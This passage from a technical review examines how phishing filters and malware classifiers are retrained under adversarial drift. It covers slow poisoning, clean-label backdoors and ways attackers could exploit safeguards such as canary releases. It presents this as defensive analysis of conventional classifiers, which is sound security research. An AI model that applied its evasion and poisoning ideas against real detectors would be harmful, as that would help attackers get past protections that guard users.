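In an empty region of the feature space, no legitimate data pull the centre back, so a slow attack can succeed. For example, a phisher could run harmless pages with an unusual layout for months. Analysts would correctly label them legitimate, and the filter would learn to accept the layout before the phisher used it in an attack. Because these pages persist, as real drift does, and are correctly labelled, a detector that looks for brief disturbances or wrong labels has no basis for rejecting them.

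The assumption can also make a detector miss real drift. Real phishing campaigns are often small and brief, and fake tax-refund pages return every spring. A detector that discounts small, periodic changes could ignore pages that the filter needs to learn.

### Backdoors that arrive with the retraining data

An attacker gains little from provoking a bad update if the operator soon notices that accuracy has dropped. The attacker can avoid this by planting a backdoor, a hidden association between a pattern of feature values, called the trigger, and the label the attacker wants. The model still classifies ordinary samples correctly but misclassifies malicious ones that carry the trigger.

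Monitors that look for lost accuracy can't detect a backdoor until the attacker uses its trigger. Automatic safeguards can have the same weakness. *Advanced behavioral malware detection* describes a pipeline that retrains on 10,000 recent samples after an alarm, then gives the new model 1%, 5%, 10% and finally all of the traffic, and restores the old model if the error rate rises by more than 10%. These checks are a sensible protection against crude poisoning, but a backdoored model would pass them.

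Poisoned samples can reach a model through tampered public datasets or corrupt labelling services (*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, 2026). Ariffin et al. (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, consider an attacker who can alter the old samples that an intrusion detector stores and retrains on at each update. Poisoned samples can also get in through pseudo-labels, which no human checks. *ADAPT* (2025), which uses pseudo-labels to update malware detectors, describes defence against targeted poisoning as an open challenge.

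In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds a trigger to harmless samples and doesn't need to change any labels. Analysts correctly label the samples as harmless, and the model learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmlessness. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) warned that drift detectors could help such samples get into the training data. New software and samples with a trigger both look unfamiliar, so an operator who retrains on whatever looks new may include both.

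One proposed defence is to add increasing amounts of noise to a sample and measure how much the model's output changes. If the noise destroys the trigger, the output should change sharply. It should change less for samples from ordinary drift, and least for familiar samples.

The first tests used network traffic, with triggers in 5% of the harmless training samples. The eight backdoored models chosen for testing were at least 97% accurate on clean data, but let through 77% to 86% of malicious samples with the trigger. In one test, Gmail traffic represented new, harmless data. At a moderate noise level, the output changed by about 225% for samples with the trigger, 150% for Gmail and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. The best detection thresholds were between 140% and 160%, which is around the Gmail average, so the defence could also reject much of the new data that the model needs to learn.

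Existing tools did worse. DUBIOUS, an earlier backdoor detector from the same group, caught 96% of the poisoned samples but had an error rate of 32%, mostly because it flagged harmless traffic. Its error rate was 72% on the unfamiliar Gmail traffic. CADE, a drift detector that measures how far a sample lies from known classes, couldn't separate poisoned Android apps from drifting ones.

These experiments started with models that already had a backdoor, so they don't show how often retraining would introduce one. Yudin and colleagues also didn't test triggers designed to survive the noise.

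Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) simulated the retraining step in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. Their defender retrains on the files that a drift detector ranks as most unusual, and has an analyst inspect the 500 most unusual new files. To succeed, a malicious file has to fool the classifier and stay out of those 500. The attacker knows a tenth of the original training data and plants harmless files that contain a trigger. To isolate the effect of poisoning, the researchers added only poisoned files during retraining.

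When 100 poisoned files, less than half a percent of the training set, were used against a Windows malware classifier, 87% to 100% of the malware with the trigger fooled it. But the trigger was already a successful evasion attack without poisoning. It fooled a classifier trained on no poisoned data 96% to 100% of the time, so the poisoning added nothing. Poisoning made a clearer difference on Android apps with a small trigger, where 4,000 poisoned apps raised the success rate from about 72% to 87%.

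When the attack targeted both the classifier and CADE, planting more files sometimes made it less successful. CADE compresses each file into a short list of numbers from which it must be able to reconstruct the original. When it had many similar poisoned files to tell apart, it ran out of room near the centre of the harmless class and moved files with the trigger further away, where they looked like drift. In one test, increasing the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 roughly doubled the average distance of malware with the trigger from that centre, from 1.15 to 2.33. In a version of CADE with more room, the distance hardly changed, at 0.63 and 0.59. This effect offers little defence because an attacker can plant fewer files.

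Retraining might weaken a backdoor by accident, but an operator can't count on it to remove one that an earlier update let in. *CatBack* (2025) simulated drift in a quarter of a dataset's columns and retrained poisoned models on the changed data. This affected the attack's success rate, but how much depended heavily on the model.

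## Deciding when to retrain

A filter that never retrains stays open to every evasion attack that works once, but each retraining gives attackers a chance to plant data. Operators commonly choose the moment in one of four ways:

| Trigger | What it needs | How it fails under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Labels for each update | The attack runs until the next date, and attackers can plant data just before it |
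| Error threshold | A steady supply of recent labels | Late labels delay it, small attacks stay below it, and wrong labels can set it off |
| Drift alarm alone | A monitor, plus labels or pseudo-labels to train on | Attackers can evade the monitor, or provoke an update on data they planted |
| Alarm, then confirmation | A monitor, plus labels after each alarm | False alarms use up the labels, and an attack that raises no alarm goes unchecked |

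Attackers can't trigger an update that follows a fixed schedule, but they can exploit the time between updates. If the operator retrains every 14 days, an attack that starts at a random time runs for an average of seven days before the next update. Phishers can also detect an update when pages that used to get through are blocked. If they then find a new weakness quickly, they have nearly the full 14 days to use it. Varying the dates makes the next update harder to predict but doesn't shorten the average wait.

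Retraining when the error rate passes a threshold requires labels even when there is no drift. Retraining on a drift alarm alone can work without labels, as in Chinavle and colleagues' spam-blog system. Predict-Detect uses labels to confirm each alarm before retraining, so it needs them only after an alarm. Confirming alarms this way is the best default for a phishing filter, with an infrequent scheduled update in case the monitor misses an attack.

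### What an alarm has to be worth

Whether to act on an alarm depends on how likely it is to be true. Suppose an attack costs $500 a day and the next scheduled update is 10 days away, so ignoring a real attack costs $5,000. Labelling 500 pages costs $500 and training costs $300. Let $p$ be the probability that the alarm is true, and assume for now that an update stops the attack immediately. Retraining on the alarm pays if

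$$5{,}000\,p > 500 + 300, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > 16\%$$

If the operator labels the pages first and trains only if they confirm the attack, the $300 is due only when the alarm is true:

$$5{,}000\,p > 500 + 300\,p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \frac{500}{4{,}700} \approx 11\%$$

Both options use the same labels, so confirming first is always cheaper if it causes no delay. A one-day delay costs $500 when the attack is real, which makes retraining at once cheaper when $p$ is above 37.5%.

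Real updates don't take effect immediately. If labelling and training take three days, an update can prevent only $3,500 of damage, and the two thresholds rise to about 23% and 16%. If the attack pages have the same features as legitimate ones, retraining prevents no damage, so no alarm justifies it.

In Sethi and Kantardzic's tests on four security streams, 5 of the feature monitor's 12 alarms were true, a high enough share to make them worth acting on. But if an attacker provokes nine false alarms for every true one, $p$ falls to 10%, and an operator who follows the rule will ignore all the alarms, including the true ones.

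The operator can counter this by labelling in stages. Suppose the filter is normally 98% accurate, so 50 pages contain about one error. If accuracy has dropped to 88%, they contain about six. Those 50 labels cost $50, and the operator buys the other 450 only if the first batch looks bad. This pays if

$$5{,}000\,p > 50 + 750\,p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > 1.2\%$$

A small first batch will miss mild attacks. Where phishing is rare, 50 random pages would contain almost none, so the operator should label pages of the kind that set off the alarm and compare the filter's error rate on them with its past error rate on similar pages.

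### Adding the risk of poison

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new batch contains poisoned data that works, and that a poisoned update would do $20,000 of harm. That adds an expected $1,000 to every retraining. Retraining on the alarm now pays only above 36%:

$$5{,}000\,p > 500 + 300 + 1{,}000$$

With confirmation first, the risk arises only if training goes ahead, and the threshold is about 14%:

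$$5{,}000\,p > 500 + (300 + 1{,}000)\,p$$

The risk of poisoned data therefore strengthens the case for confirmation. If poisoning would do $100,000 of harm, the expected loss from each retraining is $5,000, as much as the attack would cost. Training on unchecked data would then be unjustified even if the alarm were certainly true.

These calculations assume that poison is equally likely after true and false alarms. Confirming an alarm before retraining helps only when the alarm is false. It doesn't stop an attacker who plants poisoned data during a real evasion attack, because it tests the deployed filter, not the new batch. The calculations should also count only the harm that waiting would avoid. If the same poisoned pages will enter at the next scheduled update anyway, ignoring the alarm only delays the damage by 10 days.

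### Schedules and alarms with a limited budget

Four studies from 2026 test parts of this decision. None includes attackers who respond to the model, so their results apply directly only to ordinary drift, noise and faulty data.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared never retraining with retraining on a fixed schedule, when error crossed a threshold, or when ADWIN detected a difference between older and newer error rates. The study allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings per stream, and each new model replaced the old one only after a delay. It didn't test a monitor that works without labels, or a confirmation step.

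The experiment tested a simple linear classifier on artificial streams of 10,000 samples and on streams of 50,000 built from two sets of real records, one of network traffic (LUFlow) and one of loans (LendingClub). LUFlow contains real malicious traffic, but the experiment created the drift by combining different pools of traffic and adding artificial changes, and nobody was trying to evade the classifier.

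In half of the comparison, the model also learned from every labelled sample as it arrived. The choice of trigger then hardly mattered, and every policy finished within 1.3 percentage points of never retraining. Dasari concludes that operators should prioritize this kind of continuous learning over better triggers. That makes sense if true labels arrive immediately, as they did in these experiments. But a phishing filter gets few labels and gets them late, and with continuous learning, every sample would give an attacker a chance to poison the model.

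When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, the trigger mattered a great deal. These are the average accuracies after the drift on the artificial streams:

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

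The fixed schedule clearly did best under abrupt and gradual drift. The error threshold was ahead under recurring drift, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The schedule also did best on LUFlow under abrupt drift, with 88.4% against 78.0% for the error threshold and 61.8% for ADWIN, but that stream had only three versions.

The error threshold lost mainly because it was set too low. Dasari calibrated the alarms on abrupt drift, looking first for settings with at most one false alarm before the drift, then for the shortest delay. On the artificial data, this gave a threshold of 27% over the latest 200 samples, for a model with a normal error rate of 23.8%. Chance alone gives a 200-sample error rate a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so the threshold was only about one standard deviation above normal. With short delays,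 the policy used up its budget before the drift began, and its accuracy under abrupt drift was 49.3%, about the same as never retraining.

The calibration also included a threshold of 35%, nearly four standard deviations above normal. By the same arithmetic, the abrupt drift would have pushed the error past it after about 80 samples. Long training delays also happened to preserve some of the budget. The policy couldn't start a new retraining while another was in progress, so it had some budget left when the drift came, and its accuracy rose to 71.7%, slightly higher than the fixed schedule's average. The study is therefore good evidence against a badly calibrated error threshold on a limited budget, but much weaker evidence against error thresholds in general.

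ADWIN, by contrast, often raised no alarm during gradual drift and left most of its budget unused. But on a set of card transactions that Dasari tried and rejected, 3.5% of which were fraudulent, it used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations. This suggests that it may also work poorly on data where phishing pages are rare.

Random errors used up the limited update budget here, but an attacker who could briefly raise the measured error rate might deliberately use it up. The operator can prevent this by limiting how often alarms may trigger an update and by keeping a few updates in reserve.

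A fixed schedule can also miss updates if retraining takes longer than the interval between them. If a new model takes 520 samples to train and deploy, and an update is due every 500, the system misses every second update and retrains 10 times instead of the planned 20.

### Fewer updates for evolving malware

Retraining on a fixed schedule looks worse when every update costs money. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) measured how many updates an alarm could save on Android malware. They sorted 23,190 samples from five malware families by date within each family, then divided each family into batches of 50. In each experiment, a classifier had to distinguish one changing family from a fixed set of samples of another.

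Researchers compared a static model, a new model for every batch, and a new model only after a detector signalled drift. Their best detector used a one-class support vector machine, which learns the region where most samples in a batch lie. The detector calculates the ratio of samples outside that region to samples inside it, and signals drift if the ratio changes by more than a set amount in a later batch. Of the other two detectors, one measured how well the samples formed clusters, and the other measured the distance between the distributions of neighbouring batches.

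These are the results for a small neural network, with each detector at a middle setting between fewer updates and higher accuracy:

| Policy | Average accuracy | Batches that required a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Static model | 82.5% | None after the first |
| New model for every batch | 96.7% | All |
| One-class SVM alarm | 94.9% | Under 35% |
| Clustering alarm | 94.8% | Under 42% |
| Distribution-distance alarm | 93.8% | Under 31% |

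The one-class SVM avoided about two thirds of the updates for a loss of 1.8 percentage points. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on the price of an update. With the illustrative figures above, skipping those updates saves more than $500 per batch. That is attractive if the extra errors do little harm, but not if each missed piece of malware can shut down a hospital.

The results in this comparison are more favourable than those a real deployment would produce. The researchers acknowledge that they tuned every classifier on the test samples, because the batches were too small to set some aside for tuning. They also chose the detector settings after seeing how accurate the resulting models were. Each detector received samples from a single family, so the stream was already sorted by true label. A real monitor would receive a mixture of families and a lot of harmless software, which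 these experiments left out.

The drift was real, and some of it probably came from malware writers trying to avoid detection, though they weren't trying to evade these classifiers or their drift alarms. An attacker who knew about the one-class SVM could try to keep the share of outliers steady while changing the malware.

### Retrain, alert or roll back

An operator who doubts an alarm has options besides retraining and doing nothing. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework called RAR with three responses: retrain, keep the current model and alert a human, or undo an update by restoring the previous model.

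RAR retrains only if three conditions hold, which the researchers call gates:

1. A drift detector has raised an alarm.
2. Labels have arrived for at least 70% of the training window, normally 2,700 samples.
3. The current model's accuracy has fallen by a set amount, five percentage points by default.

For the third gate, RAR compares recent accuracy with accuracy before the estimated start of the drift. It leaves out the 200 samples just before that point, so that early drifted samples don't lower the pre-drift accuracy. If the detector has raised an alarm but either of the other gates is closed, RAR sends an alert and monitors the stream more closely.

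A new model then has to pass a two-stage trial on live traffic, known as a canary. It first handles 20% of the samples until 300 of them have labels, then all of them until another 600 have labels. RAR restores the old model if the new one is clearly less accurate, if it does worse than always predicting the commonest class, or if the inputs look corrupted. To replace the old model for good, the new one also needs

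$$z = \frac{n_{\text{new}} - n_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{new}} + n_{\text{old}}}} \ge 1$$

where $n_{\text{new}}$ counts the samples that only the new model classified correctly, and $n_{\text{old}}$ those that only the old one did. With 60 and 40, $z$ is 2 and the new model stays. With 52 and 48 it is 0.4, and RAR goes back to the old one.

After a rollback, RAR blocks retraining for a while. If poor accuracy triggered the rollback, a further severe drop in accuracy can end the block early. If corrupted inputs triggered it, the block lasts until the inputs look normal again or a time limit runs out.

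### Did the extra responses help?

Sadeghian and colleagues scored each policy by its number of correct predictions minus the cost of its actions:

$$U = \text{correct predictions} - C_r N_r - C_a N_a - C_b N_b$$

$N_r$, $N_a$ and $N_b$ count retrainings, alerts and rollbacks. The costs $C$ are measured in wrong predictions. An alert costs 5% as much as retraining, and a rollback costs 20% as much. The tests used eight real streams, including electricity prices, flight delays and insect data, and five more with injected drift or data corruption. None contained attacks. Labels arrived 800 samples late.

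When each retraining counted as no more than one error, retraining either on a schedule or after every ADWIN alarm scored highest on every stream. RAR beat the ADWIN policy on only 3 of the 13 streams. RAR did better when the penalty for retraining was large. On four streams, it beat all three alternatives (the schedule, the ADWIN policy and never retraining) over a range of penalties. Depending on the stream, that range started at between 41 and 237 errors per retraining and ended at between 961 and 1,984.

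An $800 update to a phishing filter costs as much as 800 errors if each error loses $1, which is inside all four ranges. If each error loses $20, the update costs as much as 40 errors, just below all four ranges. So even for one filter, the right policy depends heavily on the loss per error, which few operators could estimate with confidence.

The researchers also tested a policy close to the cost rule above. After an ADWIN alarm, it multiplied the estimated loss of accuracy by the expected number of samples until the next drift, and retrained if the result was at least the cost of retraining. This simpler policy did better than RAR on 10 of the 13 streams when the cost of retraining was at most 10 errors. At a cost of 1,000 errors, RAR did better on five streams and worse on seven, and the difference on the remaining one was too small to decide. But on a stream of forest data at that higher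 cost, the simpler policy almost stopped retraining, and accuracy fell to 42.5%. A cost rule can greatly reduce accuracy if it underestimates how long a new model will remain useful.

The evidence that rollback helps was poor. One stream contained subtle corruption designed to spoil retrained models so that a rollback would be needed. RAR rolled back in 22 of 30 runs after the corruption began, but its accuracy was still almost five percentage points lower than the ADWIN policy's. A separate test removed the canary, and with it every rollback. This improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams when retraining took few resources, because the canary had rejected too many models that would have helped.

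RAR's retraining was much harder to trigger, though. On the stream with injected abrupt drift, RAR retrained twice per run before the drift, compared with 17 times for the ADWIN policy. Some of these early updates may have been useful, since the original data also changed over time. The lower count is probably RAR's most relevant result for an operator worried about provoked updates.

### Which response suits a suspected attack?

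The first response to a suspected attack should be an alert that starts the labelling. If the alert doesn't start it, the filter keeps letting phishing pages through. The operator should retrain if the labels confirm an evasion attack and the features can separate the attack's pages from legitimate ones.

Rollback suits a poisoned update, as long as the operator notices the poisoning and has kept a version of the model from before it. A canary release can catch crude poisoning, but not a backdoor that nobody uses during the trial. Rollback is the wrong response to evasion, because an earlier model is likely to have the same weakness or an older one.

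An attacker could also exploit RAR's safeguards. If an input feature moves more than three standard deviations from its usual value, RAR treats this as corruption and hides the affected samples from the drift detector. This is sensible for a broken sensor, but it could also hide an attack that changes a feature drastically. An attacker might also make inputs look corrupted during a canary, which would cancel the update and block the next one.

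The timing of a block on retraining matters even without an attacker. The researchers built a stream in which real drift soon followed corrupted data, expecting a simple waiting period of 5,000 samples to block retraining for too long. It didn't, because an unrelated rollback had started the waiting period before the corruption, and both that block and RAR's had ended by the time the drift came. After seeing this result, they built a second stream in which the corruption itself started the block. The simple waiting period was still blocking retraining when the drift began in all 30 runs, while RAR's rule, which ends the block once the inputs look normal, had lifted it 146 samples earlier.

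Each RAR update also takes about 2,800 labels (1,890 to open the second gate and 900 for the canary), compared with 500 in the earlier example. At $1 each, the labels alone would cost more than five days of the attack would. Someone running a phishing detector could reasonably adopt RAR's alert and keep an old model ready, as RAR does, but use a much smaller canary.

### Waiting for enough data

Retraining as soon as an attack is confirmed may be a mistake, because the first few attack pages may not represent the rest. In *When to Retrain After Drift*, Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026) propose CALIPER, which estimates when enough data have arrived after an alarm to retrain. It applies to forecasting, where a model predicts the next values of a series, such as readings from a car's sensors.

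CALIPER assumes that similar situations tend to have similar outcomes. If a car has braked hard at a certain speed before, those moments should help predict what happens next time. After each new reading, the method does the following:

1. Take the previous reading as a test case and find how far each earlier reading since the alarm lies from it.
2. Give each earlier reading a weight $w_i = e^{-\theta r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its relative distance. A larger $\theta$ concentrates the weight on the nearest readings.
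3. Check that enough readings still count at the largest $\theta$.
4. For seven values of $\theta$, predict the new reading with a weighted linear regression and add the error to a running total.
5. Retrain if the total error never rises as $\theta$ increases.

Step 3 uses the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which is 100 for 100 equal weights but close to 1 if a single reading has nearly all the weight. With $d$ measurements per reading, CALIPER requires at least $3(d+1)$. For data with 46 features, like the phishing pages in the Predict-Detect tests, that would be 141.

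Fujiwara and colleagues tested CALIPER on body movements, car sensors, a simulated chemical plant and simulated chaotic systems, none of which involved an attacker. They compared it with waiting for a fixed 128, 512 or 2,048 readings before retraining. The best fixed number varied with the data. A small neural network's mean squared error on the body movements was 9.9 after 128 readings and 23.9 after 512, but on the chemical plant 512 was the best fixed choice. CALIPER had a lower error than all three fixed waits in both cases, with 7.1 on the body movements. With a different model on the chemical plant, however, CALIPER's error was 2.06, compared with 1.85 after waiting for 128 readings.

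An operator can't use CALIPER in its current form on a phishing filter. Web pages come from thousands of unrelated senders, so one page is little help in predicting the next, and step 5 would have no meaningful pattern to find. CALIPER needs no labels because each new reading shows whether the forecast was right, but a phishing page doesn't come with a label. CALIPER was also designed for sudden changes, while a phishing campaign may grow gradually.

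The question behind it still matters, because waiting has a price during an attack. Take the attack that costs $500 a day, with 10 days to go until the next scheduled update. Suppose that an update after one day would block 70% of the attack pages, and one after four days would block 95%. The remaining damage is then

$$500 + 9 \times 500 \times 0.3 = 1{,}850 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 4 \times 500 + 6 \times 500 \times 0.05 = 2{,}150$$

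Using the early, worse model saves $300 compared with waiting four days for a good one. Using the early model and then replacing it with the good one leaves $1,100 of damage, plus $300 for the second training, or $800 if it also needs new labels. Either way, the total is less than the cost of waiting for a single good update. Phishers may change their pages again after the first update, and then the data the operator was waiting for would describe an attack that had already ended.

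A quick update carries more risk of poisoning if the attacker can plant only a limited number of pages, because it trains on a smaller batch. Fifty planted pages make up 10% of a batch of 500, but 2.5% of a batch of 2,000.

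## Choosing the retraining data and recovering accuracy

After an alarm, the operator has a batch of recent pages but often can't afford to label them all. Suppose the batch has 500 pages, the budget covers 25 labels, and a tenth of the traffic is phishing. A random sample would include two or three phishing pages, which is hardly enough to learn a new attack from. With active learning, the model instead helps choose which samples an expert labels. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, describes active learning as the predominant technique for countering concept drift, but also as costly and slow.

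### Labelling the pages on which the models disagree

Sethi and Kantardzic's method, disagreement sampling, uses their hidden detection model to choose the samples. The hidden and visible models disagree on attack pages that fool only the visible one, so the method starts with pages on which the models disagree. It picks these at random until it has used half the budget or run out of them. The rest of the budget goes to random pages on which the models agree. Most of these should be legitimate, and the retrained filter needs examples of that class too.

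They judged the result by the F-measure,

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of "phishing" verdicts that are correct and $R$ is the share of phishing pages that the filter catches. If 90% of its "phishing" verdicts are correct, a filter that catches half the phishing pages scores 0.64, and one that catches 82% scores 0.86.

The table compares random and disagreement sampling on their synthetic dataset, with 500 samples collected after the alarm. The brackets give the malicious share of the labelled samples:

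| Malicious share of the stream | Collected samples labelled | F-measure, random sampling | F-measure, disagreement sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.89 (36%) | 0.91 (61%) |
| 10% | 10% | 0.72 (10%) | 0.86 (43%) |
| 10% | 5% | 0.65 (8%) | 0.86 (48%) |
| 5% | 10% | 0.78 (4%) | 0.88 (33%) |
| 5% | 5% | 0.66 (4%) | 0.84 (48%) |

In the third row, malicious samples rose from 2 to 12 of the 25 labelled. Only about 12 of the 25 came from the disagreement pool, so nearly everything in that pool must have been malicious.

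Some of the differences are noise. When Sethi and Kantardzic labelled all 500 samples, both methods had the same training data, yet their F-measures differed by 0.05 at 5% malicious traffic. The gain from 0.65 to 0.86 is far larger than this difference, but the gain on the balanced stream is not.

A classifier can learn a lot from 25 labels on this dataset because any one of its ten features separates the classes almost perfectly. Disagreement sampling also beat random sampling on the other three datasets, including the phishing pages, but only in a test with 10% malicious traffic and 10% of the samples labelled.

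The operator can't take the error rate in such a labelled set at face value. Suppose a false alarm goes off while the models disagree on 20 of 500 pages, and the filter is wrong on half of those and right on all the others. Its true error rate is 2%. But if 12 of the 25 labelled pages come from those 20, it will be wrong on about 6 of the 25, or 24%, and the false alarm will look like a confirmed attack. Weighting each group by its share of the batch corrects this:

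$$\frac{20}{500}\times\frac{6}{12} + \frac{480}{500}\times\frac{0}{13} = 2\%$$

Choosing samples cleverly can also backfire when the budget is very small. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, compared seven selection methods on a dataset of 1.5 million Windows files, with monthly updates. On a scale from 0 to 100, a random forest scored an average F-measure of 66.3 without updates and 91.4 with every file labelled. Three of the methods did as follows:

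| Share of each batch labelled | Random | Most uncertain first | BADGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.7 | 68.3 | 78.3 |
| 2% | 81.4 | 71.4 | 81.9 |
| 5% | 83.1 | 85.3 | 86.5 |
| 10% | 86.5 | 90.4 | 90.3 |

BADGE selects samples that are informative but differ from one another. Picking only the most uncertain samples can produce a batch that doesn't represent the rest of the data, and at budgets of 1% and 2% it did much worse than picking at random. On Android apps, where only one in ten was malicious, an SVM did better with the most uncertain samples than with random ones at every budget, probably in large part because random sampling finds few malicious apps in such data. Disagreement sampling picks at random within each pool to spread its risk.

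At 10%, the best methods nearly matched full labelling. But a tenth of 1.5 million files is still up to 150,000 labels.

### True labels or the model's own

Pseudo-labels cost nothing and are available at once. *ADAPT* recommends them as an interim solution while true labels are delayed.

Labels chosen by an ensemble's majority vote do harm when an attack has already fooled most of the members. Suppose three of five members classify a new kind of phishing page as legitimate. The majority label is then "legitimate", and retraining on it teaches the mistake to the other two. The filter lets through the same pages as before, but the vote on them changes from 3–2 to 5–0. Before retraining, 6 of the 10 pairs of members disagreed on every attack page. Afterwards none do, so retraining has also removed the disagreement that could reveal the attack. If the attack had fooled only two members, retraining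 on the majority label would have corrected them.

Retraining on ensemble labels worked on Chinavle and colleagues' spam-blog data because the ensemble's majority vote correctly classified 93% of the newer blogs before any retraining. True labels still gave slightly better results.

Many methods accept only confident predictions as pseudo-labels. This removes borderline mistakes, but it doesn't help against the attackers in Sethi and Kantardzic's simulations, who discarded any sample the model seemed likely to be uncertain about. Their attack samples would pass a confidence check and enter the training data with the wrong label.

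Even without an attack aimed at the model, wrong pseudo-labels can reinforce themselves, because each new model learns from the previous one's errors. *ADAPT* calls this self-poisoning and gives the example of DroidEvolver, an ensemble that detected Android malware and updated itself on its own predictions. When later researchers tested it with a realistic proportion of malware, its performance suddenly collapsed. Their improved version also soon deteriorated if it relied on pseudo-labels alone.

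Minnei and colleagues found similar results on the Windows files. Retraining on pseudo-labels alone gave an F-measure of 60.9 at best, lower than the 66.3 of a model that was never retrained. Pseudo-labeling 80% of each batch lowered the F-measure to about 56.

*ADAPT* reports better results than its baseline models on five malware datasets. It uses separate confidence thresholds for malware and harmless files, since malware changes more, and it assumes that the drift is gradual. If the boundary between the classes moves a little each month, the old model still labels most new samples correctly, and the next model can learn the new boundary from those labels. An evasion attack may move the whole malicious class in one step, and the old model then mislabels the malicious samples, where correct labels matter most.

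Pseudo-labels are safer when combined with a few true labels. Minnei and colleagues obtained true labels for 1% or 2% of each batch, retrained the model, and then used the updated model to label some of the remaining files. This worked better than using the true labels alone, but the pseudo-labels added little when the labeling budget was larger. The reported combinations are those that scored best in the test, so an operator who has to choose one in advance should expect a smaller gain.

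### Five rounds of attack and repair

Attackers can test a repaired filter just as they tested the old one. *Trident* cites a finding that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them.

Sethi and Kantardzic simulated five such rounds, each 20,000 samples long. In every round the attacker probed the current model, attacked it from the halfway point, and then started again on the retrained one. The figures are average accuracies over all 100,000 samples, with the labelling rate in brackets:

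| Dataset | Static model | MD3 | Predict-Detect, same split | Predict-Detect, reshuffled | Full labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 55.1% (0%) | 54.9% (0%) | 87.7% (5%) | 90.5% (5%) | 94.8% (100%) |
| Mouse movements | 54.8% (0%) | 54.9% (0%) | 96.5% (6%) | 96.8% (5%) | 97.6% (100%) |
| Phishing pages | 50.7% (0%) | 62.4% (2%) | 93.1% (6%) | 94.7% (5%) | 95.7% (100%) |
| Digits | 52.9% (0%) | 73.0% (2%) | 91.5% (7%) | 93.5% (5%) | 95.0% (100%) |

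With reshuffled features, Predict-Detect detected five drifts on every dataset and used 1,000 labels for each. It finished 0.8 to 4.3 points below full labelling.

Surprisingly, the phishing filter did better over five attacks than over one. In the single-attack test, Predict-Detect with reshuffling averaged 91.3% accuracy, and full labelling averaged 93.8%. Once labelled, the simulated attack pages were probably easier to separate from legitimate pages than the original phishing pages were. Pages made by real attackers may be harder to separate.

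Average accuracy also depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose each attack lowers the filter's accuracy by 45 points for 1,100 samples, until an update takes effect. One attack every 20,000 samples lowers average accuracy by 2.5 points. One every 5,000 lowers it by 9.9 points, even though the monitor and the retraining work equally well in both cases.

### Reshuffle the features or keep the split?

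After a confirmed attack, the operator can retrain both models on the features they already have, or rank all the features again and redistribute them between the models.

In the toy example, the visible model checks domain age and the hidden one checks the links. Phishers have moved to old domains, so domain age no longer separates the classes. If the operator keeps this split, the visible model has nothing useful to learn from. If the operator moves the links to the visible model, accuracy recovers completely. But phishers who test the new filter can discover that links matter, and once they copy those too, neither feature will separate the classes.

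The choice matters less when there are more features. In the five-round test, reshuffling raised accuracy by 0.3 to 2.9 points. Keeping the split also caused one or two extra alarms on three of the datasets, and each alarm used 1,000 labels.

These results measure the benefit of reshuffling but not its main drawback, because the simulated attacker didn't combine what it had learned in different rounds, as a patient attacker could. If each reshuffle put a random half of the features in the visible model, about 97% of the features would have appeared there at least once after five versions.

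Sethi and Kantardzic say they found no documented attack of this kind, but they still advise against reshuffling when it can be avoided. They suggest retraining with the old split first, checking by cross-validation whether the models are accurate enough, and reshuffling only if they aren't. This seems right for a phishing filter, where keeping the split lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. An operator facing many unrelated attackers, each of whom sees only one version of the filter, has less reason to avoid reshuffling.

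### When the classes overlap

Neither choice helps if the attack pages have the same features as legitimate ones, as in data nullification. To check for this, the operator can hold back some of the new labels, train on increasing shares of the rest, and measure accuracy on the held-back pages. If accuracy keeps rising, more labels should help. If it levels off far below where it was before the attack, and a more flexible model does no better, the features probably don't distinguish attack pages from legitimate ones well enough.

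A stability score from Minnei and colleagues can help locate the problem. For each feature, they test whether high values are still associated with the same class as in the training data. The score is the share of features that keep their association minus the share that lose, gain or reverse one. On the Windows files, its correlation with the F-measure was 0.72. They test each feature separately, so the score can miss a change in how features combine.

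The lasting repair is to add a new feature, but the operator then needs that feature's values for the training data. A phishing page that has gone offline can't be measured again, so the operator may have to collect a new dataset.

Sometimes the operator can't measure anything more on the page itself and needs another source of data, such as the domain's registration history or reports from users. For malware, running a file in an isolated environment reveals behaviour that its code may hide. This takes time, and *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) notes that it doesn't scale to the volume of new malware.

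Until a better feature is ready, analysts can review the pages in the overlapping region. In the earlier example, 1,200 pages shared the same features and 300 of them were phishing. At $1 a page, reviewing them all costs $4 for every phishing page found. A bank may find that worth paying, but the cost grows with the number of legitimate pages in the region.

### Forgetting old attacks

A filter that learns to detect a new attack may stop recognising an old one. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it is a particular risk when the operator updates a model only on new data. In the published version of Predict-Detect, for example, both models retrain on the newly labelled samples alone. If those samples contain no fake tax-refund pages, the update does not train the filter to keep blocking such pages.

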